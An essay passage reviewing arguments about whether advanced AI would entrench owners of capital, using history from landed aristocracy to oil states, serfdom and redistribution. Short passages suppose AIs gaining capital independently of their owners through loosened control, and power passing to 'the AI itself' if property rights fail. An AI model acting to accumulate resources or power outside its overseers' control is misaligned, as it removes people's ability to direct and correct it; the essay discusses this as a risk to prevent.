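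The timing also complicates Millidge's story. According to the Economic History Society's *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'*, the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914, if not later. By 1928 the wealthiest aristocrats, the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, had slipped to seventh and eighth place on the list of top incomes. Wartime inflation, higher taxes and a farming depression had hurt landed fortunes, while some industrialists had profited enormously from the war. Many landlords' farm incomes had already fallen steeply after 1878, in some cases by half. Industrial competition was therefore only part of the cause of the landowners' relative decline, and its effect on the very richest of them took more than a century to show.

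Reviewing David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* in the *London Review of Books*, the historian Lawrence Stone judged that most landed families had gone or nearly gone, except for a handful of the richest. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster kept much of their wealth because they happened to own large estates in central London, which became more valuable as the city grew.

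### How much would have to leak?

Millidge's remaining reason is that rapid growth dilutes old fortunes. He calls it essentially impossible to keep ownership of a fast-changing economy without capturing 100% of the new value. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that a share L of the owners' returns goes to newcomers, and that the economy grows by g in each round. Each round then multiplies the owners' share of the economy by:

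(1 + (1 − L)g) / (1 + g)

If g is 1, the economy doubles every round. The last column below uses the sixteen doublings from Laine's calculation about ending poverty and assumes that the owners begin with everything.

| Share of returns that leaks | Rounds until the owners' share halves | Owners' share after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 92% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 44% |
| 25% | 5.2 | 12% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1% |

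This is only an illustration, which assumes that the leak stays constant and that newcomers keep all the returns on their own capital. But it shows that Millidge overstates the effect of a small leak. With a 1% leak, the owners would still hold more than nine-tenths of an economy that had grown 65,536-fold. With a 50% leak, their share would fall to 1%, although they would be about 650 times richer than when they started. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, so an equally large leak after automation would quickly end their dominance.

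In Britain, much of the wealth that leaked from the aristocracy went to industrialists who rose by their own enterprise, a route Laine says AI will close to humans. Millidge expects AIs to be the newcomers this time, building up capital of their own while humanity as a whole becomes the declining aristocracy. Both could be right, since human families could keep their places relative to one another while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero.

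AIs can take that role only if they can hold wealth or act independently of their owners. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual loosening of control, and he wants to prevent them. If his advice worked, it would keep wealth from passing to AIs and make the fixed human social order that Laine describes more likely.

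### Bottlenecks, heirs and latecomers

Some of Laine's readers objected that "capital" is too broad. They argued that once AI makes labour cheap, profits should flow to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earths. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. His reply supports the idea that owners as a class will stay ahead, but individual owners could still lose their places. Someone whose wealth is all in a recruitment agency could be ruined while the owner of a power station becomes a billionaire. The medieval nobility likewise outlasted most of the families in it.

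In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers whether inheritance might break up great fortunes. If a tycoon and each of his descendants have four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. Artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children. Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because some of the rich would choose to keep their fortunes undivided.

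Settling other planets might give people a chance to start again. Alexander notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars, so the rich could not fill the galaxy by themselves. They might compete for settlers by offering good terms, or populate their worlds with their own descendants. Most people might then never meet anyone much richer than themselves. This would make the hierarchy less visible and perhaps more pleasant, but settlers would still have no way to overtake their planet's owner.

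Alexander also suggests that the widest gap might be between generations. Suppose everyone receives a universal basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments briefly grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saves half of the first payment will have $25 million a year later. People born after the boom could never catch up, and after a thousand years they might greatly outnumber the early savers. Alexander offers this as a reason to doubt a simple divide between plutocrats and everyone else. But this scenario strengthens Laine's prediction that children will live in their parents' shadow, because it makes rank depend even more on being alive at the right time.

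### Incumbents and upstarts

Rich companies often lose to poorer ones today, and one reader of Laine's essay gave Google as an example. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had its own chips, data centres and enormous profits. Yet in late 2024 it seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another reader thought the gap was already tiny. Google had been slow to take up language models, but by then its Gemini models seemed competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's wealth may have helped it recover, but had not put it ahead. The newer companies had money too, since Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon backed Anthropic.

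Laine replied to the reader that large companies lose partly because they are bad at finding talented people and slow to act on what they know, and that AI workers would reduce both problems. Such a company could watch for any start-up whose software began to earn money, copy the product at once and sell the copy to its existing customers. The contest between Google and its rivals cannot test this, because during most of that contest they all still relied on scarce human researchers.

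### Would property rights survive?

Today's owners of capital can keep their lead only if their property rights are enforced. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks several of those premises are hidden and implausible, including that humans will still own most capital and that everyone will respect property claims even when they cover whole galaxies. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* similarly argues that it would be odd for AI to become so capable yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025.

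Mowshowitz also sees a dilemma in whether AIs could own property. If they could, they would invest better than people and eventually hold all the capital, but if they couldn't, they would find it hard to do business. The second problem seems less serious, because an AI could trade on a company's behalf, as human employees do now, without owning anything. This would still depend on the AI continuing to act for the company's owners.

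Property could survive if AI systems stay obedient. Developers train them to follow their companies' rules, and rich shareholders and governments would have good reason to keep the existing system. A benevolent AI might prefer to share everything out, but Alexander thinks this unlikely because companies and governments would each rather have AI obey them than follow its own moral judgement.

If property rights did fail, power would probably pass to whoever controlled the most capable AI, whether that was a company's leadership, a government or the AI itself. Today's shareholders could then lose everything, as John Howard's family did after Bosworth, but with less hope of getting it back. Unless the new rulers shared their power, their rule could be as permanent as the order Laine fears.

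## Would people without capital keep a claim on power and wealth?

Most people would enter a society with advanced AI owning very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Once they could no longer earn a living by working, these people would need governments or rich donors to choose to support them. Their prospects therefore depend on why governments support people now.

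### Why states treat people well

Laine gives three reasons why states have come to care more about their citizens over the past few centuries. Enlightenment thinkers persuaded people that individuals matter. Economic growth and technology let states afford to help their citizens, whereas most pre-industrial states would have gone bankrupt trying to look after their poor. Industrial competition rewarded states that had skilled workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to do their jobs. Laine thinks people underrate the effect of competition. He notes that even the Chinese Communist Party wants efficient markets and educated citizens.

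AI would make it even cheaper to help people, and Laine is unsure how it would affect moral beliefs. But he expects that investing in people would no longer help a state compete. A feudal lord had a reason to keep his peasants alive, because he wanted to take as much from them as he could. A state that runs on AI would have nothing to take from its people. Laine thinks this might be better than feudalism, since nobody would gain by exploiting them. But they would be irrelevant to the state, and spending money on them would leave less for the AI that keeps it ahead of its rivals.

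It is unclear how far this would push spending down. Laine conceded to one reader that a trivial fraction of such a rich economy might be enough for everyone to prosper, and that rival states might manage to cooperate.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools and roads, but one that sells oil needs only enough workers and infrastructure to get the oil to a port. Many such countries have grown slowly and stayed poor, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it would also replace soldiers and officials, and will not run out as oil does.

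They apply the same reasoning to the claim that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no incentive to fund schools.

Oil states differ widely, however, in how much their people benefit from the wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund.

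Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos was fighting a left-wing rebellion when he began building his welfare state. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They doubt the threat of revolt would work again, because autocrats could use AI to spot plots early and drones to defeat an uprising.

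Political scientists also dispute how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. The oil states show that rulers who don't need their people's work can neglect them for decades, but not that they usually will. A country's institutions before the windfall seem to matter a great deal.

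### Scarce labour after the Black Death

Valuable work is not always enough to give people leverage. The plague of 1347 to 1351 killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people and made the survivors' work much more valuable. Peasants gained in England, where wages rose even though Parliament tried to hold them at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. But in much of eastern Europe, lords later tightened their control. A Polish law of 1496 restricted peasants' right to leave, and Russia bound its peasants to the land permanently in 1649.

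The economist Evsey Domar (1970) explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* why scarce labour can lead to serfdom. Where land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and has no reason to pay rent. A landowner who does no farm work can then live off his estate only by forcing people to stay. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of idle landowners cannot all coexist. His theory fits Russia, where conquests in the sixteenth century opened new land and peasants moved there. But it also implies that serfdom should have returned to western Europe after the plague, and Domar acknowledged that this did not happen.

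The historian Robert Brenner argued in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided these different outcomes, which population alone could not explain. Villagers in western Germany had long managed common fields together and had learned to defend their rights as a group. In the east, where lords had organised much of the settlement, villages had weaker institutions. Brenner's critics thought he neglected trade and population growth. The timing partly supports them, because eastern serfdom hardened mostly after 1500, when the population was recovering and lords could profit from exporting grain.

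Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) combined these ideas in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. In their model, an employer can pay for force that makes it worse for a worker to refuse a job. The worker accepts if:

u ≥ ū − g

Here u is what the worker expects to get from the job, ū is what they could get elsewhere, and g is the amount of force. Scarce labour raises the price of what each worker produces, which makes force more profitable. But if other employers are competing for workers, it also raises ū, which makes it more expensive to get hard work out of them and so reduces the return on force. Coercion grows or shrinks depending on which effect is larger. A serf who could escape to a nearby town was better off than one whom neighbouring lords would send back.

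Valuable work therefore gave people leverage only where they could withhold it. This complicates Laine's account, because rulers who need workers may respond by tying them to the land. But it doesn't help people whose work is worth nothing. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer would have no reason to coerce or hire them, which is very close to Laine's distinction between an exploited peasant and an irrelevant citizen.

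### Why states built schools

Mass schooling is an obvious example of a state investing in its people, and some economists explain it much as Laine does. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Oded Galor and Omer Moav (2006) argue that factory owners came to support public education because skilled workers made their machines more profitable. They tested this using British MPs' votes on the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling. MPs from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to vote for it, even after Galor and Moav controlled for party.

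The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks states had a different motive, which was to teach obedience. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), her study of 109 countries over two centuries, found that state-controlled primary schooling typically began almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries, most children already had access to it when democracy arrived. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars and other mass violence, hoping that the children of rebellious people would learn to obey. Prussia was still overwhelmingly agricultural when it ordered children to attend school in 1763.

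Both explanations could be right, since Galor and Moav's test concerns secondary schools in a mature industrial economy and Paglayan's mainly concerns the origins of primary schools. If governments built schools to get skilled workers, they would lose that reason once advanced AI replaced those workers. But if they built schools because they feared their people, the reason could outlast wages for as long as people remained dangerous. Governments would then have a motive to keep teaching obedience, which is not the good treatment Laine hopes to preserve, though they might find that AI surveillance could keep people obedient at lower cost.

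### Could wealth spread without wages?

Laine's claim that societies almost never reduce inequality by choice comes from *The Great Leveler* (2017), by the historian Walter Scheidel. Scheidel identified four violent causes of falling inequality. One was war, which reduced inequality substantially only when it mobilised a whole society. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of all income fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, after bombing, inflation and wartime controls had wiped out their returns.

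AI would weaken some of these violent causes too. The Black Death reduced inequality by making workers scarce, but a plague would not raise wages in an economy that no longer used workers. Mass warfare reduced inequality partly because governments that conscripted millions of men also taxed the rich heavily, and a government with a robot army would not need conscripts. Laine's premises therefore imply that large falls in inequality should become even rarer.

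The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes this history. His *Richer and More Equal* (2024) shows that the richest 1% in several European countries owned more than half of all private wealth in about 1910 but only around a fifth by the 1980s. He attributes most of this fall to ordinary families buying homes and building up pensions. The rich did not become poorer over the century, but everyone else's wealth grew faster. The top 1%'s share fell by about as much in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars. Scheidel replies that even Sweden mobilised heavily and built its welfare state under the threat of war, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall would have happened without the wars. Still, Waldenström's evidence suggests that Laine goes too far in saying levelling has "basically never" happened by political choice, since governments helped by widening access to education, credit and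 pensions.

Families paid for these homes and pensions out of wages. A bank lends to a young couple because it expects them to earn for thirty years. Trammell and Patel point out that workers' savings also helped the next generation, because the extra capital raised young people's wages. Full automation would end both processes and so close the peaceful route that Waldenström describes.

A government could replace wages by handing out capital directly. Suppose that each year it takes a share t of everyone's capital and divides it equally among the whole population. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population and owns a share x of the capital, its share the following year is:

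(1 − t)x + tp

If the poorer half start with nothing, a levy of 1% a year would give them a quarter of all capital after 69 years, and a levy of 3% would do so after 23. This assumes that everyone earns the same return and that the recipients keep what they receive. If they had to sell it to buy food, they would never catch up, so they would also need an income.

### Would voters tax the rich?

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. Voters may tolerate large fortunes today because capitalism drives growth, but he expects them to be less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats. High enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal. His prediction depends on governments staying democratic. He thinks they might if many companies and states have powerful AI and none can assemble a coalition strong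 enough for a coup. He suggests that officials check which side AI systems are instructed to obey when their developer and the government conflict.

Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than earnings. The main obstacle is that owners can move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much in the other country as in the one that raised taxes. At a return of 100%, it takes a year at most.

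Tax havens are small today partly because they have few workers. Robots would remove this limit, and a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective tax would need international coordination, which they expect to become harder. Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid the problem because they can't be moved abroad, but those resources earn only about 5% of world income. A capital tax would also slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on reinvesting profits.

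Promises to share future wealth may not last either. Alexander praised OpenAI's original structure, under which investors could earn at most a hundred times their stake and the rest would go to a non-profit. OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, leaving its non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the company. Voters can help only where they have power, and by Laine's figures, about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies and 27% live in closed autocracies.

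### Power without work

Whether democracy would last is harder to say. One theory is that it spread because industry concentrated workers who could organise and strike. If so, it might fade once nobody needs their labour. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI may let many more people make biological weapons, for example, and a society might find a safer way to give everyone enough of this kind of power to demand a say. They compare this to people starting to go to the gym after the physical work that had kept them fit disappeared.

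One weakness of the gym comparison is that people need nobody's permission to exercise, but ordinary people could keep this kind of power only if those with more of it agreed. The ability to destroy is also a poor basis for democracy, because it would give a majority no advantage over a fanatic. One person with a virus can threaten as much harm as a million people with the same virus.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a democracy in real control of its capital would redistribute on a massive scale, but he doubts that voters would stay in control once they contributed nothing to the economy or the army. People without capital would then depend on charity from governments or private donors. He also cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who argues that humans' share of the useful capacity for violence would fall to zero as well, so threats would stop working.

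Drago and Laine take an ancient example of power following military usefulness from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as massed infantry replaced the chariot-riding elite, power spread and economic inequality fell. A robot army would centralise power as bronze did, unless its weapons became cheap enough for everyone.

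Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and could not win a war, yet they receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies because they vote. But they live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves and who would resist a government that stopped holding elections. If nobody worked or fought, the right to vote would depend on habit, law and belief. These can be strong. Laine thinks political institutions might lock in liberal values, and he calls democracy the best thing in people's favour. But no society has tested whether democracy can last when no voters work or fight.

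### If everyone is rich, does rank matter?

Several readers on LessWrong argued that if AI makes everyone extremely rich, people will be able to satisfy almost all their personal wants with very little. One reader asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Large fortunes would matter mainly to people with unlimited aims, such as deciding what happens to distant galaxies.

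Other readers disagreed. One assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, and compared someone who spends $1,000 a day with the owner of a galaxy who spends $10<sup>30</sup>. If a dollar a day counts as zero well-being, the galaxy's owner is only ten times as well off. But doubling their spending would benefit each of them by the same amount, so both would still want more. New inventions may also give the rich more to buy. No amount of money could buy an iPhone in 1990, and a future fortune might buy greater intelligence or a longer life. Rank would then matter more than it does now.

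Alexander makes the most cheerful case for abundance in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks AI will most likely bring either extinction or plenty for all, and that a few oligarchs would take everything in only a narrow range of outcomes. Even then, he writes, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Mowshowitz would also happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies, provided the political order was stable.

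The argument depends mostly on that proviso. One LessWrong reader doubted that the rich would stay so generous towards strangers, since advanced AI might change the culture that produces such pledges. Someone given a moon out of kindness might also lose it if the donor's heirs felt differently. Drago and Laine make this objection to abundance in general. They accept that abundance would soften competition, but they see no point at which greed or rivalry between states would naturally stop, and they doubt that any arrangement in which most people have no power would stay stable in the long run.

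Laine agreed with his critics that material needs would probably be met if humans kept control and something continued to restrain despots. In a review of his own essay in early 2026, he wrote that his real subjects were power, ambition and dynamism. He also admitted that he should have mentioned high officials, as well as owners of capital, as people with an interest in keeping things as they are.

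Laine also suggests in the review that the longer a social order lasts, the better people become at exploiting its rules without doing anything useful. In the past, this eventually weakened a civilisation until it collapsed or invaders replaced it, and a new order began with different rules. If AI kept the economy running and the rulers secure, nothing would interrupt the decay, and a rich, peaceful society could get steadily worse at producing new ideas. Laine does not test this against history, and he says he has no general theory of why dynamism matters so much to him.

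Laine names two questions he cannot yet answer. One is how far competition explains why modern institutions treat people well, and in which AI futures that explanation would still apply. The other is what makes a culture dynamic, and how this depends on material conditions and on who has power. He doubts that knowing how fast AI will improve would settle either.
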